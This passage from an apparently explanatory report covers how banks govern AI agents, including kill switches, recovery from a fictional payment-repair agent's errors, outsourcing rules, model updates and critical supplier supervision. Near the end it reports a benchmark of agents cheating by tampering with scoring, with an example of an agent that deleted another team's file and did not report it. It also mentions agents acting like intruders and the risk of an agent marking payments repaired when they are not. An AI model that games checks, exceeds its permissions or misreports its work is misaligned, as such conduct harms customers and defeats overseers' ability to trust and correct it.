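The term "kill switch" also comes up in a separate debate about the most advanced AI models. On 30 September 2026, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that such models were improving themselves and that society risked losing meaningful oversight of them. He called for rigorous testing before and after deployment to make sure that "intervention is both possible and effective" (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). A formal regulatory framework might follow, but he did not think it was the right place to start. He wanted an agreed way for regulators and policymakers to test self-improving models and intervene in them (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*).

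Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, uses the term "kill switch", which is stronger than Bailey's wording in the passages Ingham and Lyon quote. Bailey was also writing about frontier models in general, not about agents that banks run. His test is still a good one for a bank, because a switch that exists on paper may not be effective. The bank could check by pressing the switch during a quiet hour and counting the payments that still go out.

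Earlier that month, the UK government had rejected a national kill switch for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, summarising a BBC report). A bank's switch does not have this weakness, because the bank issued the agent's credentials and can withdraw them wherever the model runs.

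Payment networks could in principle do something similar from outside. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that withdrawing an AI system's access to networks such as Visa or SWIFT could serve as a de facto kill switch. This would suit an agent with its own access to a network. The payment-repair agent's payments go out as the bank's, so a network could block them only by blocking the bank or by relying on the bank to label which payments are the agent's.

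### The harm that stopping can do

Some members of the AI Consortium worried in February that kill switches could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system also impeded payments across the financial system. They also thought agents may act too fast for the usual process of passing a problem up to someone senior enough to stop it.

The choice is fairly easy for the payment-repair agent. The bank should let a night-shift employee stop it without asking anyone. If the employee stops it for an hour because of a false alarm, and nobody is available to repair payments by hand, about 300 rejected payments arrive an hour late, a delay most customers would hardly notice. If the alarm is genuine and the employee spends that hour trying to reach a manager, 12 payments worth £24,000 go to the wrong people.

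An agent that checks card payments for fraud is harder to stop. Without it, the bank must either let every payment through unchecked or block them all, and both could do more harm than an agent that is wrong 4% of the time. The bank needs a fallback between the two, such as a simple rule that blocks only large payments to new payees. An agent that talks to customers also needs a planned way to stop, because someone reporting a stolen card should not lose the conversation halfway through. These decisions belong in an incident playbook, which fewer than half of the surveyed firms have.

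A Consortium workshop proposed four steps for when an AI system's outputs go wrong, according to the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A firm identifies the type of failure, detects how it shows up in practice, works out the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contains it with controls chosen in advance. The steps are useful for preparation, but a firm that followed them in order during a live incident would be diagnosing the fault while the agent was still running, as Knight's staff did. With a fast agent, the firm should contain the failure first and have software save the logs automatically, so that stopping the agent does not destroy the evidence. The steps also end at containment, before most of the repair work.

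### Finding someone else to do the work

After an outage at the model provider, all 20 of the fictional bank's repair staff could work on new cases, but after a faulty update the bank would also need people to look for the agent's mistakes.

The agent handled 2,700 payments in nine hours, and 108 of them were wrong. If checking a payment takes five minutes, the same as repairing one, checking them all takes 225 hours of staff time. The whole team would need 11 hours and 15 minutes, during which 3,375 new rejected payments would arrive. A bank that had planned only for an outage could have enough staff to run its fallback but far too few to check the agent's work as well.

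The staff also have to be able to repair payments without the agent. People who have spent a year approving its repairs may no longer remember how to trace a payee themselves, and new employees may never have learned. The bank could have each team member repair a few payments by hand every week. This takes up a little of the time the agent saves, but the bank can also use those payments as new cases for testing the agent.

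A second AI model can handle the full volume immediately, but its usefulness depends on what went wrong. If the provider has released a faulty update to one model, another model from the same provider may work well, though the previous version of the original would be better if the provider still offers it. If the provider's whole service is down or it has suspended the bank's account, its other models are probably unavailable too.

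A model from a different provider solves that problem, but not every problem. Suppose the agent picks the wrong payees because someone loaded an out-of-date directory of bank codes. Any model that reads the directory could make the same mistakes. The Consortium's members noted that AI failures can be correlated even when the underlying models differ. Since the bank will rarely know the cause in the first hour, it should not switch models automatically. Before switching, it could run the second model on a few hundred old payments, which takes minutes. Staff could then check the model's first new repairs.

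### Payments, messages and records

The recovery chapter of the DFSA's paper begins with how to complete unfinished work and reconcile outcomes. In a foreword, Bryan Zhang says the goal is to restore operations "with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records", not just to restore service. For the payment-repair agent, reconciling outcomes would mean comparing what each customer asked for, what the agent changed, what the bank sent and where the money arrived.

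The bank has to deal with unfinished work first, because some payments may still be going through. It can return payments that the agent has not touched to the queue for staff to repair. It should check payments that the agent has corrected but the bank has not sent, since it can still cancel them without harm. Payments that the bank has sent without receiving a confirmation are harder. The bank has to look up each of these by its reference number, because resending them all would make some customers pay twice and resending none would leave some bills unpaid.

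Settled payments are harder to undo. The bank generally cannot take money back from an account at another bank. It has to ask that bank for help, and the recipient may already have spent the money. The bank therefore needs to know exactly which payments were wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 errors and give a good estimate of the error rate, but about 96 customers would still be missing their money. Software could narrow the search by comparing each payee's name with the name on the receiving account. If it flagged 240 payments, the team of 20 could check them in an hour, but the software might miss payments that went to someone with nearly the same name as the payee.

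The bank also needs a starting point for the search, because it knows when it noticed the fault but not necessarily when the fault began. If its log records the model version behind each repair, it can start with the first payment after the update. Otherwise, staff have to work backwards until they stop finding errors.

A firm cannot unsend its agent's messages. Suppose a lender's agent tells 500 customers, without the lender's agreement, that they may skip a mortgage payment. The lender can send a correction, but some customers will already have spent the money. The lender may have to honour the agent's promise, or at least waive the late fees. Customers will also have two contradictory messages about money from the same company, so the correction has to be easy to tell apart from a scam.

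If the fictional bank restored its payment database from a backup made before the update, it would lose 2,592 correct repairs and everything staff and other systems had entered since. To reverse only the agent's wrong changes, the bank needs a log of the old and new value each time the agent edits a record. The agent should not be able to edit this log.

Wrong records can also cause new mistakes. The payment-repair agent consults past payments when it corrects a new one, and that history now includes the 108 misdirected payments. If the bank fixes the model but leaves those records in place, the agent may find last week's wrong account and use it again. Other agents and employees may have relied on the same records, so the bank has to check who read them.

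Compensation depends on this work too. After an outage, customers can usually tell that the bank failed them, and many will complain. But when an insurer's agent wrongly rejects a claim, the customer may assume that the policy did not cover it. The insurer therefore has to review the agent's decisions and contact people who do not know they are owed money, rather than wait for complaints. Paying the original sum may not be enough if the customer has also paid a late fee, borrowed money or lost a house purchase as a result.

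### Restarting the agent

After an outage, engineers can usually confirm within minutes that a system works. An agent that sends 4% of payments to the wrong people would seem to be working, so the bank needs better evidence that it has been fixed. The bank could test the agent again on old payments, which should include the ones it got wrong, but even 1,000 runs without an error would not rule out an error rate as high as 0.3%.

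The bank could then restart at 60 payments an hour and have staff check every repair before it goes out. Checking takes as long as repairing, so this would occupy five employees and save no labour at first. The backlog would keep growing, and managers would want to clear it by running the agent at full speed, just when the bank had the least reason to trust it. The playbook could set the conditions for each increase in speed in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them under pressure.

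### Enhanced recovery and agent error

When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance lets its customers reach their money. In the June speech, Breeden asked whether regulated firms also need enhanced recovery options for their core systems when the disruption is operational, and gave three possibilities: one institution picking up another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022; completely separate fail-over systems at key firms; and the ability to rebuild compromised systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. Breeden raised these as questions "in a cyber context" and did not propose them for agents.

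Having another bank take over would reduce the harm caused by stopping. If the fictional bank had to suspend all its payments because it no longer trusted its records, its customers could still buy food and pay rent. But the second bank would need to know how much money each customer had, and if an agent had corrupted the balances, the second bank would make payments based on the same errors. This arrangement would also not help find or recover misdirected money, and it would be far too drastic for 108 wrong payments.

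Separate fail-over systems could help with agent error, depending on how the bank builds them. A backup that runs the same agent on the same model would repeat the fault, and one that continuously copies the main database would copy the wrong payees. A backup that uses conventional software and staff, and keeps its own record of customers' original instructions, would let the bank stop the agent without stopping the service. The bank could also check the agent's changes against that record.

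Rebuilding from bare metal is almost entirely a defence against cyber attack. An intruder may have hidden software in a bank's systems, and starting with empty machines reliably removes it. An ordinary agent error leaves nothing hidden to remove, and the rebuilt system would have the same model, permissions and faulty update. The main exception is an agent that has behaved like an intruder, as the OpenAI agents did in July, or that criminals have hijacked. The bank might then have to rebuild any machine on which the agent could have installed software.

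## Outsourcing and third-party rules applied to model providers

After an incident, the fictional bank can rebuild its own machines but cannot repair the model behind its payment-repair agent, which another company owns and runs. Many firms are in this position. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 53% of high-materiality AI systems, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their in-house systems, only 24% reported it for third-party systems.

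Regulators let a firm hand work to a supplier, but the firm stays fully accountable for it. The firm therefore has duties before it signs a contract, while the contract runs and when it exits the contract. For UK banks and insurers, most of these duties are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), known as SS2/21. The latest version takes effect on 18 March 2027. In the EU, the main duties are in articles 28 to 30 of DORA.

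### Outsourcing, purchase or neither

Under the PRA's definition, a firm is outsourcing when a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise perform itself. The PRA treats "off-the-shelf" machine learning models and open source software as purchases rather than outsourcing. Outsourcing and purchases are both third-party arrangements, a wider category that covers any product or service someone provides to the firm.

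| How the bank gets its model | Likely UK classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor runs the whole payment-repair service | Outsourcing | The vendor does work that the bank's staff would otherwise do |
| The bank builds the agent and pays for access to a hosted model | Outsourcing or another third-party arrangement | The model works out the repair, but the bank's software carries it out |
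| The bank buys a finished model and installs it on its own servers | Purchase | The PRA lists off-the-shelf models as purchases |
| The bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it in-house | Purchase or neither | The PRA lists open source software as a purchase, but the bank may have no relationship with the developer |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the model. A bank that does this may have no contract for the model, and so no supplier to audit or leave. The developer cannot change or withdraw the bank's copy, but it also might not warn the bank about a flaw.

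Access to a hosted model is the hardest case to classify, and the PRA's examples do not settle it. The bank could call it outsourcing, because employees used to work out the correct payee and the model now does this all day. The bank could also call the model a tool, because its own software reads the records and edits the payment.

Whether a hosted model counts as outsourcing used to matter more. The earlier text of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS2/21* applied some of its detailed expectations only to outsourcing. From March 2027, firms must notify the PRA of every material third-party arrangement and list it in a register, whether or not it is outsourcing. But the chapters on contracts, audits and exit plans still mostly refer to "material outsourcing". For other material arrangements, the PRA asks only for suitable controls in proportion to the risk. A bank that classed its hosted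 model as a purchase rather than outsourcing would still have to report it but would have more freedom over the contract. It would be safer to apply the outsourcing terms to any hosted model whose output can change a payment or a customer's account.

DORA covers a hosted model whether or not the bank calls the arrangement outsourcing, because it regulates ICT services, which include digital and data services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers generally falls outside the supplier rules, although DORA's general duties on technology risk still apply.

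### Deciding whether the arrangement is material

A material third-party arrangement is a contract with an outside supplier whose failure could seriously harm the firm, its clients or financial stability. The PRA tells firms to consider a "defect or failure" in the supplier's performance, which is broad enough to include a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. The PRA's three worked scenarios are narrower, involving a security tool that stops working, a data centre that fails during an update and a payments supplier whose disruption delays settlement.

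The PRA also expects firms to treat an arrangement as material if they send confidential data to the supplier, give the supplier privileged access to important systems, or rely on timely delivery to stay within an impact tolerance. The payment-repair agent sends customer records to the model provider, so the arrangement is material on that ground alone. AI models for trading are on the PRA's list of arrangements that it would generally expect to be material.

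The FCA's own test of materiality considers intolerable harm to clients and risks to the financial system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Conduct Authority adopted guidance on material third-party arrangements (FG26/4)*. A model that decides complaints might therefore be material for the FCA even if its mistakes could never threaten the bank.

An arrangement can also become material gradually. A bank might sign a contract for a model that drafts emails, and two years later have a hundred agents running on it. The PRA expects a firm to reassess an arrangement when it plans to use the service more. But if each department added a few agents of its own, nobody may have planned the growth. The bank could set a trigger for reassessment in advance, such as the first agent that can change a customer's record.

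Once the bank decides an arrangement is material, it must notify the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) before entering into it or significantly changing it. The PRA originally proposed notification only for arrangements that needed a high degree of due diligence, risk management or governance. It explained in *PS7/26* (2026), its policy statement on the new rules, that covering all material arrangements would match the approach of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and reduce the burden on firms. The FCA's *Reporting material third party arrangements* gives the same start date for the FCA's wider notifications.

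The PRA says it is unlikely to respond to a notification unless it needs more information or wants the firm to act, so its silence does not mean it has approved the bank's model.

The firm also submits its register every year. The register has to list the companies in each supply chain without which the supplier could not deliver the service. This should reveal when a software vendor depends on a model provider, and will help the authorities choose suppliers for direct supervision. But the PRA's data categories do not include the model version, so a bank's entry could stay the same through a year of model updates.

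### Investigating the provider and the model

Before a bank signs a material outsourcing contract, the PRA expects it to examine the supplier's finances, ownership, expertise, security and subcontractors. The bank should also check whether the supplier could cope with a sudden rise in demand. These checks cover most of what could go wrong with cloud storage, but a model provider could pass all of them and still supply a model that often picks the wrong payee.

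The bank therefore has to test the model on its own work. The PRA warns that a supplier's general track record may not be sufficient evidence by itself, and the same is true of a high score on a public benchmark. The bank could run each candidate model on 1,000 old payments, with the tools and instructions the live agent would have, and record which version it tested.

The PRA also expects firms to look for backup suppliers at this stage. DORA's article 29 requires a firm to consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already has several contracts with that supplier. Firms can easily neglect these questions when one supplier works well. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from six states, made between 2019 and 2023. Over a third of the lenders sent more than 99% of their automated decisions through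 a single provider's system. These were conventional underwriting systems, but the finding shows how far lenders will rely on one outside supplier.

### What the contract should contain

The UK and EU rules set out similar contract terms. The middle columns of the table below summarise the UK terms for material outsourcing and the EU terms for services that support critical or important functions. The last column applies them to the payment-repair agent.

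| Subject | SS2/21 | DORA | What the bank needs for its agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service levels | Quantitative and qualitative performance criteria | Precise performance targets | A named model version as well as a promise of uptime |
| Audit | Full access and unrestricted audit rights for the firm and the PRA | Unrestricted inspection, or agreed alternatives where an audit would affect other clients | Records of which version ran when, and the provider's test results for it |
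| Notice | Any development that may materially affect the supplier's ability to meet service levels | Any development that might have a material impact on the service | Warning before each update or withdrawn setting |
| Data | Where the supplier keeps it, and prompt access if the supplier fails | Where the supplier processes it, and its return if the supplier fails | Whether the provider stores customer records or trains models on them |
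| Subcontractors | Conditions for using them, and a right to object where appropriate | Whether the supplier may use them, and on what conditions | The names of the companies behind a vendor's product |
| Leaving | Termination rights and exit strategies for planned and sudden exits | Termination rights and a transition period | Access to the old version while the bank tests another |

The service levels matter most for an agent, because the provider's duty to give notice depends on them. Suppose the contract promises that the model will be available 99.9% of the time and answer within two seconds. The provider would still meet both service levels after the faulty update in the earlier example, so it could argue that it had nothing to report.

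The provider would have good reason to refuse a bank's request to guarantee accuracy, because it does not know who the right payee is and the result also depends on the bank's records and instructions. A more realistic clause would require the provider to keep a named model version unchanged for a fixed period and give notice before retiring it. The bank would then measure that version's accuracy itself.

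Model providers' published standard terms for business customers tend to fall short of these rules. Providers typically promise to notify customers of personal data breaches, and offer independent security reports instead of inspections. The PRA accepts such reports as evidence, but expects a firm to check that they cover the systems it relies on. For material outsourcing, the PRA also expects the firm to keep the right to inspect the supplier on site, and to tell its supervisor if it agrees to another form of assurance.

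The gap in incident terms is larger. After the faulty update, the bank would have 12 misdirected payments an hour but possibly no breach of personal data at the provider, so a clause limited to such breaches would not require the provider to tell the bank. Large banks can negotiate better terms, and some buy access to models through a cloud company that already has a contract with them for regulated services. A small insurer may have to accept the standard terms. The PRA expects a firm to report when a supplier of material outsourcing will not agree to the terms the firm needs, but does not say that the firm must reject the supplier.

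Even with an unrestricted right to inspect, a bank would learn less about a model than about a data centre. An auditor who visits the site can count backup generators but cannot find out there why a model confuses two customers. The bank would learn more from the provider's record of changes and from testing the model.

The PRA allows pooled audits, in which several firms examine a shared supplier together. Banks that use the same model could likewise pay for one set of tests on each new version, covering tasks they have in common, such as matching names to accounts. This would cost each bank less and give the group more influence over the provider. Each bank would still have to work out what the results meant for its own agents, as the PRA expects after any pooled audit.

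### From vendor to model provider to cloud

Suppose the bank buys the payment-repair agent from a software vendor instead of building it. The vendor pays a model provider for access, and the model provider rents computers from a cloud company. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, but all three suppliers can change the service.

| Supplier | What it can change | Whom it deals with directly |
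|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The agent's instructions and tools, and which model it uses | The bank |
| Model provider | The model version, its safety filters and the settings available to customers | The vendor |
| Cloud company | The computers that run the model, their capacity and their location | The model provider |

For material outsourcing, the PRA expects the contract to require the vendor to notify the bank of significant changes to subcontractors, early enough for the bank to assess the risk and object. If the vendor replaced one model provider with another, that would clearly count. A new model from the same provider might not, because the subcontractor is the same. The bank should ask for notice of both.

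The bank should agree to material subcontracting only if the subcontractor gives the bank and the PRA the same audit rights as the vendor does. A small vendor may be unable to obtain those rights from a much larger model provider, let alone from the cloud company that provider relies on. As a partial solution, the PRA lets a bank that has its own contract with the same model provider or cloud company use that relationship to assess the supplier's resilience for the vendor's product too.

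A vendor can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. In one of Han's experiments, a small open-weight model decided 32 invented financial cases, both as a single agent and as a chain of ten agents that passed reports along. The model and randomness setting stayed the same, but the single agent's most common verdict matched the chain's in only 16 cases. A larger model might be less sensitive to the arrangement, but a bank that asks its vendor only about model versions could miss this kind of change.

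A bank's backup vendor may also depend on the same model provider as its main vendor, which undermines the backup. The PRA includes this among the concentration risks firms should review. The bank can check by asking each vendor which models it uses and asking again before each renewal.

### Model updates

Providers commonly let customers choose between always using the latest version of a model and using a specific dated version. If a bank's agent always uses the latest version, its behaviour can change overnight without any action by the bank. With a dated version, the bank can decide when to switch, but only until the provider retires that version. If the bank gets the model through a vendor, the vendor makes this choice and receives the provider's announcements.

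In the 2026 survey, a quarter of the 48 respondents to a question about vendor updates said they usually accept them automatically. That is about 12 firms, so the share across the industry could be quite different. Automatic updates may be sensible for an office assistant, but for an agent that edits payments, they would replace the version the bank had tested with one it had not.

To measure how much a model's decisions can change after a pre-launch review, Han ran 32 invented cases on four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released over 185 days. The cases covered lending, trading, money laundering alerts and portfolio changes, and Han ran each one three times per version with the same instructions. The second version's most common decision matched the first's in every case. The third and fourth versions each differed from the first in three of the 32 cases, a match rate of 90.6%.

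Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. That may be an improvement, and Han does not claim that the later models were worse. But a lender that had set its policy with the first version would have become stricter without deciding to. The third and fourth versions had the same overall score but differed from the first on different cases, so a bank that tracked only the score would have seen no change between them.

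The experiment covered only 32 cases, so the true share of changed decisions could plausibly be from about 2% to 25%. It also compared versions that Anthropic had openly released, and Han acknowledges that it does not demonstrate silent changes within a fixed version.

An update can also remove a setting the bank relies on. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are, and setting it to zero makes answers more repeatable. Han found that Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts this setting. A bank that had promised its auditors repeatable tests at temperature zero would have had to change its method, even if the new model was more accurate.

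Keeping a dated version and setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee identical answers either. A smaller hosted Claude model gave a different decision in one of 320 runs under those conditions, while an open-weight model on a local machine gave the same decisions in all 320. Han presents the single difference as a counterexample, not an estimate of how often this happens.

Updating a model can change its decisions even when the model contains no randomness. Han trained a conventional credit-scoring model and then retrained it on more data, without changing the code or approval thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate across 1,937 past applications, but they reached different decisions on 23 of them. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the threshold of 0.55, which turned a refusal into a referral. If that applicant complained about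 the refusal, the bank could not use the new model to reproduce or explain it. The bank would need the old version, and if the model is hosted, the provider decides how long that version stays available.

The rules on notifying regulators do not clearly cover model updates. The PRA's examples of significant changes include changes to a service's scope, the handling of sensitive data or the supplier's ownership, but not a new version of a model. A bank could reasonably conclude that it need not notify the PRA of each update. Since the PRA does not approve arrangements, a notice for every update would add little protection, and the bank needs the information more than the PRA does.

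### Leaving a model provider

The PRA expects firms to have an exit plan for every material outsourcing arrangement. It distinguishes a planned exit, for instance to get a better price, from a stressed exit after the supplier has failed. It expects firms to test the plan as far as possible and define success with measurable criteria, including cost, time and their impact tolerances. DORA requires tested exit plans for critical or important functions and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

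The 2026 survey found that only 35% of critical, hard-to-replace cloud relationships had a tested exit plan, even though firms have used cloud services for much longer than AI agents.

The PRA also expects continuity plans to cover the possibility that the quality of an outsourced service "deteriorates to unacceptable levels". A decline in the quality of a provider's model could therefore trigger the plan without an outage. The fictional bank has already calculated that it would exceed its cap on misdirected payments if the agent's error rate rose above 1.9%, so it could start preparing to leave the provider at a lower rate, such as 1%.

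Connecting an agent to another company's model can be quick, since the surrounding software may need only modest changes. Suppose a bank's provider fails and the bank has a replacement working within six hours, well inside its 24-hour tolerance for an outage. But the bank wrote the agent's instructions for the old model, and the new one misreads some of them and picks the wrong payee in 2% of cases. It misdirects six payments an hour and reaches the bank's cap of 50 misdirected payments after 8 hours and 20 minutes. The bank would still have passed an exit test that measured only how fast the service came back.

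Models can differ even more in how they behave when a task is difficult. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

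The table shows some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
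| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A bank that moved from the best model in this table to Gemini 4 Neon would see its model's cheating rate rise from 0.8% to 8.0%. Staying with one developer would not avoid the problem, since the two Google models have widely different rates. A bank that fell back on a cheaper model from its usual provider could therefore see a larger change than one that switched providers.

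These rates suggest checking whether a payment-repair agent that has to clear its queue marks difficult payments as repaired without repairing them, which would make the replacement look faster than the original. The rates do not predict how often an agent would mishandle a payment, because Gray Swan did not test the bank's task or its controls.

The bank could keep a standby model and test it on the same 1,000 past payments as the main model. If the standby had an error rate of 2%, the bank would expect about 20 mistakes, enough to reveal the problem before an emergency. The bank should also check whether the standby asks an employee when a case has no good answer. Because the standby's provider releases updates too, the bank has to repeat the test when either model changes.

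A bank could also leave its provider by running an open-weight model in-house, and the PRA lists bringing a service back in-house among the options. The bank could keep one version for as long as it liked, but it would need suitable computers and staff. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test, so a bank that chose one for its stability might have to give the agent fewer permissions.

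More choice of supplier would make exits easier to plan. *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, published a paper in November 2026 on how competition in AI and cloud computing could support financial services. The association argues that sovereignty over technology depends on control and choice, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). But having many possible suppliers is of little help to a bank during an outage if it has tested only one of them.

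### Dividing responsibility and re-approving agents

CMORG, the group of senior executives behind the industry's AI attack scenarios, suggests a shared responsibility model, borrowed from cloud computing, as one remedy. The PRA describes the cloud version as making the provider responsible for the infrastructure and the firm responsible for what it puts there, including how it classifies, configures and monitors its data. Some duties depend on the type of service, so the two sides have to write down who does what.

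Parts of this division carry over easily to the payment-repair agent. The model provider would secure its servers, test each version and announce changes. The bank would control the agent's permissions, monitor its payments and switch it off if necessary. Checking that a new version still works for the bank's task is harder, because the provider does not have the bank's payments to test it on and the bank does not know what the provider changed. A useful agreement would require the provider to describe the change and keep the old version running for a set period, and the bank to finish its tests within that period.

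Such an agreement can prevent both companies from neglecting a task, but it does not transfer the bank's regulatory duties to the provider. When a respondent to the PRA's consultation said that the regulator's approach to policyholder protection overlooked shared responsibility, the PRA replied that the risk lies with the firm.

Han proposes a stricter remedy, under which an agent's approval expires after certain changes rather than on a set date. A firm would have to re-approve an agent whenever the underlying model or the arrangement of agents changes, or the provider alters the settings that customers can control. Han also wants firms to keep enough evidence to rerun old decisions, including the data the agent received, its settings and, where possible, the model itself. If a provider will not release the model, Han advises giving the agent less authority or running a model locally.

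This would close the gap between reviews, but it could be expensive. The four Claude versions in Han's study were released about two months apart. At that pace, a bank with 100 agents on one model would need about 600 re-approvals a year. If each took two days of staff time, the work would occupy more than five full-time employees. The bank could reduce this work by letting software re-approve agents that only draft text, and requiring an employee to decide on agents that move money or reject customers.

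The tests also have to be large enough to catch rare changes. In Han's credit-scoring experiment, about 1.2% of decisions changed. A random sample of 32 applications would have had a 68% chance of containing none of them, compared with about 3% for a sample of 300. Consistency is a poor test by itself. In another of Han's experiments, a small model gave identical answers every time because it approved all 32 loan applications, including 12 that the original credit model had refused. The bank therefore needs test cases with known correct answers, including some that the agent should reject.

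Re-approval can delay security fixes. If an update fixes a flaw that lets criminals hijack the agent, the agent stays vulnerable while the bank tests the update. The bank could instead install such an update at once and hold back payments above a certain size until the tests finish.

All of this depends on the bank learning that something has changed. If a vendor fails to pass on a notice, the bank could rely instead on the hourly run of 100 old payments described earlier. A sudden rise in errors would suspend the agent's approval, even if no one had announced an update.

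## Direct supervision of critical technology suppliers

The fictional bank can monitor its own agent closely, but it cannot see who else depends on its model provider. Regulators can see this, and in the UK they now supervise some shared suppliers directly. By early December 2026, the UK Treasury had designated nine companies for such supervision, none of them a specialist AI developer.

### What separate contracts cannot manage

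Suppose 30 banks run payment-repair agents on one provider's model, and all have chosen the same second provider as their standby. Each bank has successfully tested the switch on its own. If the first provider fails, all 30 switch within the same few hours, and the second provider may have spare capacity for only five. No bank could have discovered this from its own test, and the second provider would probably refuse to say how many other customers had the same plan.

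Contracts also give each bank little influence over a supplier that sells to every industry. A bank has no reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits its competitors, so the banks together will probably ask for less resilience than the financial system needs. Even so, 81% of respondents to the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for third-party AI systems, Wraight reports.

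The FPC started monitoring shared suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few cloud companies could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies more directly. Parliament created the necessary powers in 2023. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage disrupted Lloyds and Halifax in October 2025, and MPs criticised the government for its slow progress, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*.

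### The legal test and who applies it

The Treasury decides which suppliers become critical third parties. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure in, or disruption to, the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, how many firms use them, and what types of firm they are. The supplier does not have to be a technology company.

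Regulators usually start the process by recommending a supplier for designation, although the Treasury can act without a recommendation. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows the supplier about three months to respond and the Treasury about three more to decide. On that timetable, a recommendation in December 2026 would lead to a decision around June 2027. Parliament does not debate or vote on the designation.

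The Treasury designates a legal entity, such as a group's European cloud subsidiary, and tells it by letter which of its services are material. The regulators review this list from time to time and can change it. More detailed rules apply to the listed services, as Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains.

### What a designated supplier must do

The Bank, the PRA and the FCA supervise designated suppliers jointly and explain their rules in supervisory statement SS6/24. The rules resemble the resilience regime for banks. A supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service, set a maximum tolerable level of disruption, and test whether it can stay within that level in severe but plausible scenarios. It must also assess itself regularly and report major incidents.

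Other rules cover governance, cyber security, supply chains and changes to the service, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Six broad conduct rules also require the supplier to act with integrity, skill and prudence, manage its risks, keep its affairs under control and be open with the regulators.

The rules on communication should be the most useful ones for banks. They require a designated supplier to keep both its regulators and its financial customers informed, particularly during a major incident. Even a small insurer that could not negotiate a right to this information would receive it.

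The regulators can demand information, investigate, make further rules and commission reports from outside experts. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly, attach conditions to its services, or stop it from taking on new financial customers or serving existing ones. They could hardly stop a large cloud company from serving existing customers, because that would cause the kind of outage they want to prevent, so a ban on new contracts is a more credible threat.

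Supervision covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to finance. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designation is not the same as authorisation, and firms stay responsible for managing their own suppliers. The Treasury told MPs that designation implies no judgement about a service's quality, security or reliability. A bank therefore cannot use designation as evidence that a supplier's model is accurate.

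### The nine UK designations

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The government named the first four companies on 10 July in a press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). All four sell cloud services. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that the Treasury had found more than 65% of UK organisations rely on them for infrastructure. The Treasury designated five more companies on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three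 more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

| Designated entity | Date | Main business with financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | In effect from 13 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | In effect from 13 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | In effect from 13 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | In effect from 13 July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
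| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Announced 17 November 2026 | Aladdin, an investment management platform |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Announced 17 November 2026 | Market data and trading tools |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Announced 17 November 2026 | Payment software |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Announced 17 November 2026 | Trade processing and investor communications |
| Form3 UK Limited | Announced 17 November 2026 | Payment processing |

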